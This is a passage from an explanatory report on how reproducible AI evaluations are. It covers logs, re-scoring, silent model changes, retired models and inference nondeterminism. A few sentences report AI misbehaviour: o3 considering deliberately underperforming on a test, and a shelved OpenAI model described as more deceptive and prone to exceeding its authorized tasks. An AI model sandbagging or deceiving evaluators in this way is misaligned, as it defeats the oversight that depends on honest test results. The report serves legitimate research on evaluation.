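Inspect is written in Python, but R users have vitals, a version of it from Posit, the company Allaire founded. According to the package's tidyverse page, vitals writes its logs in Inspect's file format, so people can browse them in Inspect's viewer. Posit's *vitals 0.4.0* (2026) announced a function that reads a log back into an R table. An analyst can therefore run an evaluation in R, store the log and write the report in a format descended from Sweave.

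The lm-eval harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is an older framework that researchers often use to run standard benchmarks on open-weight models. It saves the overall scores but keeps individual answers only if the user asks for them. A well-known dispute shows why a checker would want those answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 48.8 under lm-eval and 63.7 under the benchmark's original code from Berkeley. Hugging Face researchers needed a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to the harnesses, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Masters and colleagues attribute it to the prompt templates and how each harness extracted answers, and note that neither side had published its prompts and outputs. Anyone with both sets of answers could have graded them by one rule, and any remaining gap would have come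 from something other than the grading, such as the templates.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator asks a closed model 500 multiple-choice questions. The harness stores every answer in a log, and a pattern-matching program marks 300 of them correct. The evaluator publishes the log, the harness code and a report written in Quarto.

As in Leisch's report on cats, the source file has an expression in place of the number, such as `sprintf("%.1f", 100 * mean(samples$correct))`, and the finished page says 60.0%. A reader who doubts the number could proceed like this:

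1. The reader builds the report from the published log and gets 60.0%, which confirms the arithmetic.
2. The reader looks through the 200 answers marked wrong and finds 8 that give the correct letter in bold type, as `Answer: **C**`. The program accepts only a plain letter.
3. The reader corrects the pattern and runs `inspect score` on the log, which grades all 500 stored answers again. The 8 answers now count as correct and the other 492 grades stay the same.
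4. The reader points the report at the new scores and builds it again. It now says 61.6%, which is 308 out of 500, and the tables and charts change with it.

Nobody called the evaluated model. The reader could do all this years after its owner withdrew it, at almost no cost.

Grading all 500 answers again is better than changing the 8 by hand, because a looser pattern might also accept some wrong answers. Comparing the old and new grades for every question would reveal any such mistakes. The author should also compute any comparison in the text, such as "the model just reaches our 60% threshold", since a typed sentence would not update when the score changes.

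Re-scoring also relies on code, which can produce wrong scores without stopping. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded public records from τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, and got scores 59 to 82 points too low for four files. The re-scoring command had misidentified the type of agent that produced the files, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. It printed warnings about individual steps but still gave a score. Liu recommends publishing a list of every grade that a re-score changes and making the command fail when too many replayed steps don't match.

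A checker should also be careful with someone else's log. UK AISI's *inspect score* warns that the command runs code named in the log and should be used only on trusted logs. A checker may have no reason to trust the evaluator, so it would be wise to work inside a container.

### When the grader is a retired model

The correction was easy because the grader was a small program. Suppose instead that the 500 answers are short essays, and a closed model marks 300 of them correct. A reader finds 8 answers that were graded unfairly because of the grading instructions, rewrites the instructions and runs `inspect score`. By default, the command calls the grader recorded in the log. If the grader's owner has retired it, the call fails and the reader gets no new score.

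Inspect lets the reader name a replacement grader, but the replacement may grade any of the 500 answers differently. Suppose it accepts the 8 but disagrees with the old grader about 20 others, accepting 14 that the old one rejected and rejecting 6 that it accepted. The score is now 316 out of 500, or 63.2%. Half of the increase comes from the new instructions and half from the new grader, but the total doesn't show this split. The reader could roughly separate the two effects by also running the replacement with the old instructions, but can't find out how the original grader would have graded the answers with the new ones.

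Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, show the value of stored answers and the limits of a closed grader. Four models each wrote 200 research proposals, one for each of 200 small groups of papers. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared 1,200 pairs of proposals, seeing each pair in both orders. The team archived every raw API response, and all of its analysis scripts read only from that archive, so anyone who runs them should get the published numbers.

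An internal check found 65 comparisons in which the two proposals had not been swapped. The team corrected the order and reran the grader, without new proposals from the four models. They could not have made this repair if Google had already retired the grader.

The team also had a second model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, repeat all 2,400 judgments. Doubao ranked the four models in the same order. But on the 950 pairs where Gemini had picked the same winner both times, the two graders agreed only 79.9% of the time. A replacement grader might therefore be good enough to check a ranking, but not individual grades or an exact percentage.

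Evaluators can prepare for a grader's retirement by using an open-weight grader and archiving its weights, or by running a second grader while the first is still available and publishing how often the two agree. They should also log the grader's input, instructions and decision, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends. A person could then judge the 8 disputed essays.

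### What published logs have revealed

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents and publishes their logs. One of its scaffolds for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, came from the benchmark's own repository and showed the model worked examples first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that automated log analysis found tasks from the test itself among those examples, so the team discarded every result from that scaffold. The scores had looked plausible, and the team thought it would have missed the leak without the logs.

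Liu later found more problems in HAL's logs without running any agent. On the airline tasks in TAU-bench, a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialized one by 13 percentage points. TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, but the general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded a failure. The grader ran in 98% of the specialized scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general one's.

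Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing conversations with the benchmark's own rule. The general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Much of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass without doing much. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a notice, but did not change the published numbers.

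Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that the original evaluators never asked. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely. They found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 20.6% of the cases where GAP had certified its response as safe, which they could not have discovered from the safety scores alone.

### What a log leaves out

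A log describes one run, so a reader can't tell from it how many others there were. An evaluator could run a test five times and publish the best log, and the report would still build without errors. Innocent omissions are also common. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Most dropped failures without showing a count anywhere. An evaluator can help by publishing a list of every run, including abandoned ones, but outsiders have to trust that the list is complete.

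Evaluators can also edit a log. Inspect's function for correcting a score keeps the original value and records who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file on the evaluator's computer, so someone could rewrite it directly without leaving any history. Publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would expose only changes made after the evaluator computed it.

Even a complete log that nobody has falsified may not show who took each action. TAU-bench's grader works out the correct result by performing the reference actions in the same environment the agent used, and HAL stored those actions in the agent's action list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but the log showed the complete correct sequence, so a reader who trusted the log would have credited the agent with the grader's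 work.

The exact messages to and from the model may also be missing. By default, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, though users can set it to keep them all. The raw request is useful when a setting doesn't reach the host, as happened with the reasoning effort setting on one of the hosts that Epoch AI tested. The first few calls would probably reveal a fault that affects every request, but not one that begins halfway through a run.

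Owners of closed models also often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so the harness can't store the full reasoning. This matters most for safety tests. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. Its final answer looked the same as one from a model that had never considered underperforming.

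Premise 1 therefore holds for one part of an evaluation. An evaluator can publish every step from the stored answers to the final score and, with more effort, everything the harness sent. They can't publish what happened inside a closed service, and some logs are unsafe to publish in full.

### Shared formats for results

Each harness stores its results differently, so a report written for one kind of log won't work with another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database meant to fix this. Each record has fields for who ran the evaluation, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what each score means. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Converters translate logs from Inspect, lm-eval and Stanford's HELM harness into this format.

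The field that records what a score means prevents some basic confusions. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The same predictions by Llama-2-7B on one standard text give a perplexity of 5.47 if the evaluator averages over tokens and 8.79 if the evaluator averages over words.

The database accepts incomplete records. By May 2026 it covered more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks, but 98% of the results had no record of which platform ran the model. Requiring every field would have excluded most existing results. Contributors can't overwrite accepted records, so when two results conflict, as with LLaMA-65B on MMLU, both stay, along with whatever is known about how each was produced.

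Batzner and colleagues tested what the format could add when models are queried again. They ran three open-weight models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs shared no questions because a change in the data software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank, but the new ones were not. An average score would have hidden both problems. Researchers could use the format to find such differences but not always to explain them, because the official records lacked details about how the models had run.

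*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a one-page checklist for reporting details such as the prompts, the grader's version and instructions, the records of intermediate steps, and the number of runs. Pattnayak and Bhatia checked 55 papers on systems that combine a model with search, tools or chains of prompts. Three quarters gave no information about how randomness was controlled, and 61% had no record of intermediate steps.

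Pattnayak and Bhatia then tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers from the text and appendices alone, and succeeded with two. Even two may be too many, because their breakdown lists none of the 20 as fully specifying its model or its prompts. The test also ignored any published code, so it measures how well the papers describe their evaluations, not how many a determined checker could run. They acknowledge that a completed card can't guarantee reproduction when the checker can't access a proprietary model.

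## Whether the same model can be called again

Premise 2 of the argument for transfer is that a checker can still call the model that the evaluator tested. This fails most obviously when a company withdraws the model. Angermeir and colleagues tried to run 18 studies, and for 5 of them OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Calling a withdrawn model returns an error, but a checker may not notice if a model has changed since the evaluation, or if a host's copy never matched the weights it advertises. Companies also evaluate some models that they never release to the public.

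### A changed model under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the score fell sharply even though neither version could tell the difference. The coding test had a similar flaw, because it failed the June version's answers when they had formatting marks around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability.

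That distinction matters for what the score means, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reproduce it, because nobody can get 97.6% from a model that now scores 2.4%, whatever the reason. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had openly labeled the two versions as different, so comparing them does not provide evidence of silent changes.

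Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves one model. They asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates. Because these numbers vary a little between identical requests, the team compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

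They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, and 34 were on open-weight models. The other three included xAI's Grok 4 and Microsoft Azure's copy of GPT-4o. So an open-weight model may change when someone uses it through a host, even though a downloaded copy stays the same.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of the four the team contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so the 37 changes may not all be changes to a model. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training, which is probably too small to move most benchmark scores, so some of the 37 may not have affected anyone's results.

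Larger faults can go unnoticed too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before Anthropic detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A test run in those weeks and repeated after the repair could have given different scores under the same model name, even though Anthropic had released no new version.

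Only 23% of the endpoints that the 2025 study could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The 2026 paper describes a test that needs only the text of the reply. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the likeliest next token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny numerical differences decide between them, and almost any change to the model breaks the tie.

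Suppose a checker has five such prompts, each of which the original model answers with either of two words equally often, and sends each prompt three times. An unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same word all three times on any one prompt, and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about one in a thousand, of doing so on all five. If the model being checked does so on all five, it has very probably changed.

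The team monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The host Together AI had published an explanation for one of these changes. On January 29 it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A harness that still used the old name would have logged the new model's answers under that name.

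The test is harder to use on some leading closed models. It works best at the lowest temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings users can no longer change on Claude 4.7 and later models.

### A hosted copy that differs from the original

A host can also serve the wrong thing from the first day. Hosts may compress a model's weights to save memory, add a hidden watermark to its text or set it up incorrectly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this. The tester collects one set of answers from the original weights and another from the host, using the same prompts. For any two answers to a prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then:

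*distance = average match within the original set + average match within the host's set − 2 × average match between the sets*

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two answers from the original weights match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the host also match at 12, and an answer from the original weights matches one from the host at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random sets and calculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the host is serving something different.

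The test caught a typical case of compression or watermarking 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial hosts of four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

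A service that runs Llama is easy to check because anyone with the hardware can run Meta's weights and get trustworthy answers to compare with. For a closed model, outsiders can compare the service's answers only with ones that someone collected from it earlier. They can test whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was serving the right model at the start. An evaluator could make this test possible by collecting about 250 short answers to fixed prompts on the day of the evaluation and publishing them with the log.

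The worst mismatches come from resellers. These unofficial services sell model access to people who can't reach or afford the official APIs. OpenAI's, for example, is not directly accessible from China or Russia. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and reports finding 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. At two leading 2024 conferences, 21 of 92 projects that called language models through an API had used at least one shadow API.

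Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these services by fingerprinting, which means sending each endpoint specially written questions and comparing its replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On safety tests, some endpoints looked less harmful than the official model, but one measure of harmfulness nearly doubled.

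A fingerprint match is strong evidence but not proof, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of the 187 papers, so it isn't known how many published results are wrong. If a paper did get its answers from a substitute, a checker who uses the official API will fail to reproduce them and may waste weeks looking for a fault in the template or the grader. The endpoint's address would help the checker find the real cause much sooner, but Batzner and colleagues found that evaluators rarely publish even the name of the platform.

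### Retired models

Many providers offer snapshots, which are model versions with a date in the name that the provider is supposed to leave unchanged. Snapshots make silent changes less likely, but providers retire them too. Anthropic and OpenAI publish retirement schedules that show how long some well-known snapshots last.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Last day or planned last day | Approximate life |
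|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 22, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o (second version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |

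Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for its main models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. However, it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google Cloud stops admitting new users to a Gemini model one month before retiring it, so someone who wants to check a result but has never used the model may be unable to call it a month before the original evaluator loses access.

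These periods are meant to give customers time to move their software to a newer model, but they are short for research. An evaluator who spends six months on a study and another six in peer review could easily publish after the model is no longer available.

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 after Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich had used it in a published study. Readers could still inspect the study's data and code, but nobody could submit its prompts to the model again, which was the step that had produced the data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* describes this case, and its own study lost 10 of its 15 named models within about ten weeks. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) called on developers and policymakers to find ways of retiring commercial models that let research on old versions continue,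 while accepting that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models.

Retiring a model also leaves disputes about its scores unsettled. While the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available, anyone could have tried other prompts and temperatures to find out why Anthropic and Epoch AI got different GPQA Diamond scores for it. Since it was retired in October 2025, outsiders have had only the two scores and any surviving logs.

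The original request may fail even if the model is still running. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API for every model, so anyone repeating an older evaluation at temperature 0 has to use an older version of the API and an older model. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service to shut down on November 30, 2026. Rerunning an evaluation built on it will then require another harness.

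### Models that outsiders never get to call

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

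Outsiders have good reason to want to check a result like this, because it was serious enough to stop a product and the same problems could appear in OpenAI's next model. But only OpenAI and those it gives access can query the model. If OpenAI published its logs, outsiders could re-render and re-score the tests, which would at least show what the model had done and how strictly OpenAI had graded it.

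Governments can also remove a model at short notice. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare (2026) describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A provider's notice period can't protect a checker from a government order, and OpenAI's policy explicitly allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons. When a model comes back, outsiders can use the statistical tests to see whether it is the same one, if someone stored enough of its answers before it was withdrawn.

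### Whether closed models can support evaluation at all

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research about language models. They identify three problems:

- **Versioning:** a result applies to one version, and outsiders can't be sure that they are using the same version later, or that it will still exist.
- **Credit assignment:** as described earlier, outsiders can't separate the language model from the rest of a closed service.
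- **Information restriction:** a closed service usually returns only text, and many tests need the probabilities behind the text or the model's internal states.

They illustrate the last problem with a story about a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something to use instead. A researcher may want to know whether a model assigns a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, than to "water", which is absurd. An open-weight model lets the researcher compare the two directly, but a closed model normally returns only the word it generated. Asking the closed model which ending is better tests its ability to answer questions about sentences rather than the probabilities it assigns to the words.

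How much damage these problems do depends on what the researcher wants to show.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Problems to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | None |
| Evaluate one model | Only in principle | Versioning |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Versioning, credit assignment |
| Explain behavior from outputs | Only in principle | All three |
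| Explain the internal mechanism | No | Closed services don't reveal internal states |

"Only in principle" means that a provider could solve the problem but, as far as Michaelov and colleagues know, none has. For versioning, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances about both. Snapshots let users choose an exact version, but the period set by the retirement schedules is often too short for research. Outsiders also have little besides statistical tests to confirm that a snapshot stays the same.

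One reply is that a deployed product is worth measuring in its own right. Hospitals that buy an AI service, and regulators who decide whether to allow it, need to know how it behaves with its filters and hidden instructions in place. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree. They accept that researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete products if someone solved the versioning problem, and they recommend deployed systems for studying AI's effects on people. Credit assignment is therefore a strong objection to claims about why a product is safe, such as a claim that a new training method made the difference, but a weak objection to a safety test of the product itself.

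Model versioning is a harder problem, but a dated measurement is still evidence of how the model behaved on that date, even if nobody can repeat it. People use old rainfall records in the same way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends that evaluators date every measurement, keep the raw outputs and present any ranking as a dated document.

This second reply works better for some claims than for others. If a log from March shows that a model broke into a test server, it proves that the service could do so then, and this remains true after the model is retired. If the log instead shows the model refusing 500 harmful requests, it is good evidence about the service in March, but it may no longer apply after a new filter or a silent update in April. Evidence that a system is dangerous therefore stays useful longer than evidence that it is safe, and developers usually rely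 on evidence of safety when they release a model.

### What the remedies restore

Dated snapshots let a checker request the version that the evaluator used, as long as it remains available. They seem to work fairly well at OpenAI, where the hourly monitoring found no changes on any endpoint. They don't protect against faults in the service around the model, such as the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

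Preserving a model's weights leaves open the possibility of querying it again. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers later models that see significant internal use, which could include some that are never released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

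The promise does not give outsiders access, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose out when it retires a model. The promise also covers only the weights. Repeating an evaluation of the product would also require the hidden instructions, filters and serving software from the same period.

Evaluators can query a retired model again if its developer keeps it available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it on its chat site for paying users and on the API for people who apply, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Evaluators would want the API, since a chat site may add its own instructions. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally but has not promised similar access to other retired models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It chose Opus 3 partly for its character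 and popularity, which have little bearing on whether anyone needs to check an evaluation of it. OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but customers have to negotiate this with its sales team.

Much of the expense of keeping old models available comes from serving them continuously, which checkers don't need. A provider could instead bring back each retired model for one announced week a year, and checkers could save their re-queries for that week. This would probably cost much less, although the provider would still have to keep the old serving software working.

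Evaluators can adopt the last remedy without a provider's help by running an open-weight model beside the closed one and archiving its weights. Suppose the closed model scores 60% and the open-weight model 50%. A year later, a checker reruns both tests and gets 54% and 50%. If the drop is too large to be chance, it probably comes from the closed service, because the harness still gives the old result for the model that hasn't changed. If the checker instead gets 54% and 44%, the harness or the grader is the more likely cause.

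After the closed model is retired, this comparison still lets the checker test the rest of the evaluation. The checker has to run the archived weights on a machine they control, because a copy hosted by a provider could change between the two tests.

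## Why repeated runs differ, and when two results agree

Premise 3 of the argument for transfer is that repeated runs agree closely enough for a checker to tell a wrong score from ordinary variation. Even if the evaluated model is still available and hasn't changed, a checker who sends it the same questions with the same harness will get some different answers. Part of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from how computers round numbers and how busy the server is.

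### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If *z_i* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, then:

*probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)*

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The first token's probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely token.

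Using greedy decoding to make results repeatable can change what the evaluation measures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified at the temperatures their developers suggest and at 0. With one scaffold, the open-weight model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its suggested temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at 0. Mistral's Devstral 2 scored about the same at both temperatures. A checker who ran DeepSWE-preview at 0 to get a cleaner comparison could therefore measure a score about a third lower than the published one, even if the published result was correct.

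### Rounding and server load

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, because computers round the numbers they calculate with. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078, so values in between are rounded to one or the other.

Rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

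A model's token scores come from many long sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order between runs can change the scores slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel threads is usually not what changes the order. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changes in order to this scheduling, and many engineers gave similar explanations.

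They traced most of the variation to the number of requests the server handles at once. To use its GPUs efficiently, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, often use different methods for different batch sizes. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds up the parts. For example, a sum of 1,000 numbers might be computed in one pass in a large batch but as four sums of 250 in a small one, so the rounding differs.

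The server would give identical answers if it received the same requests in the same batches. But a user controls only their own request, and other people's requests make up the rest of the batch. A checker who repeats an evaluation when the server is lightly loaded may therefore get different answers from an evaluator who ran it when the server was busy, even with the same prompts, weights and settings.

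*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect on a benchmark of 1,319 school mathematics problems, using SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and varying only the load. The answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%. Some of those changes probably cancelled out in the overall score, since an answer can change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### How one token changes an answer

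A tiny shift in probability can change which token a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs in which the same model wrote identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the model then chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Each token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the two answers could then differ.

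Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". Both are correct, so this first split would not have affected a score. Later splits among the 992 produced most of the other versions.

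Long answers give near-ties more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model greedily under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of its answers on MATH-500 diverged somewhere. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point, because most of the divergent answers either reached the same result or switched between right and wrong in ways that offset each other. On a competition test with 30 problems, the standard deviation was about nine points.

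More precise arithmetic reduces divergence. In FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% of the MATH-500 answers diverged, but the format doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues also stored most of the weights in 16 bits and converted them to 32 bits for each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

### Software that gives the same answer every time

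Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. For example, the kernel always splits a sum of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces based on how many cores are free. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order is slower because it leaves some of the GPU idle. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with one kernel improved. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into speed.

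The two main open-source serving programs now offer this as an option. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that is off unless the operator turns it on when starting the server. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, and lists the models its developers have tested it on. These include several of DeepSeek's large models and both of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

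Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary with the model and the workload. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% on one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as normal. Their own system, which keeps faster kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one is used, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

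An evaluator who runs an open-weight model for a few hours can probably accept a 34% slowdown. The slowdown matters more to a company that serves many customers from the same machines. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, because the other ten requests also had to use the slow kernels. Providers could reduce the slowdown by designing for batch invariance from the start. The developers of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 wrote batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the loss of speed as minimal.

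A mode labeled deterministic may not be deterministic for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by checking whether the raw token scores stayed the same when the batch, the division of the prompt or the reuse of earlier calculations changed. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's scores matched in every comparison, while SGLang's matched with one set of attention kernels but not with another. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores may not change the chosen token, so an evaluation might still give the same result. But an evaluator who wants to promise identical answers should first check that the model being evaluated produces them.

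The promise also applies only to a particular machine and software version. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs with the same inputs when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of work between GPUs stayed fixed. Major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A container can preserve the software, but the log should also record the GPU model.

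### What closed services let a checker control

Someone checking a result from a closed model can't switch on batch invariance, because only the server's operator can do that. They also can't see the batch size or the GPU. They can set only the temperature and, where the provider offers one, a random seed.

Anthropic's newest models no longer let users change the temperature, so evaluators can't request greedy decoding. Where the setting still exists, choosing 0 doesn't make results repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral 2 through Mistral's hosted API at temperature 0, ten times with each of two scaffolds, and the standard deviations of the scores were 1.6 and 1.7 points. Some of that variation may have come from the agent's tools instead of the API, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that hosted APIs give different answers at temperature 0 in ordinary use too.

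A seed is the starting value for a random number generator, and in statistics, using the same seed is usually enough to reproduce a result. Gentleman considered supplying one for the 400 random shuffles in the leukemia study. A generator that starts from the same seed produces the same numbers, so every reader would get the same shuffles and the same result. Another computer might round the last digit of a calculation differently, but in most simulations the difference stays in the last digit.

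With a language model, the same seed gives the same random draws, but the probabilities that determine which token a draw selects can differ between runs. Suppose the two runs that split over "know" and "have" had used sampling, and the seeded generator produced 0.48 in both. The range for "know" runs from 0 up to its probability, and the range for "have" is just above it. The draw selects "know" in the first run, where the range for "know" ends at 0.4975, but "have" in the second, where it ends at 0.4664, and after that the later draws apply to a different text.

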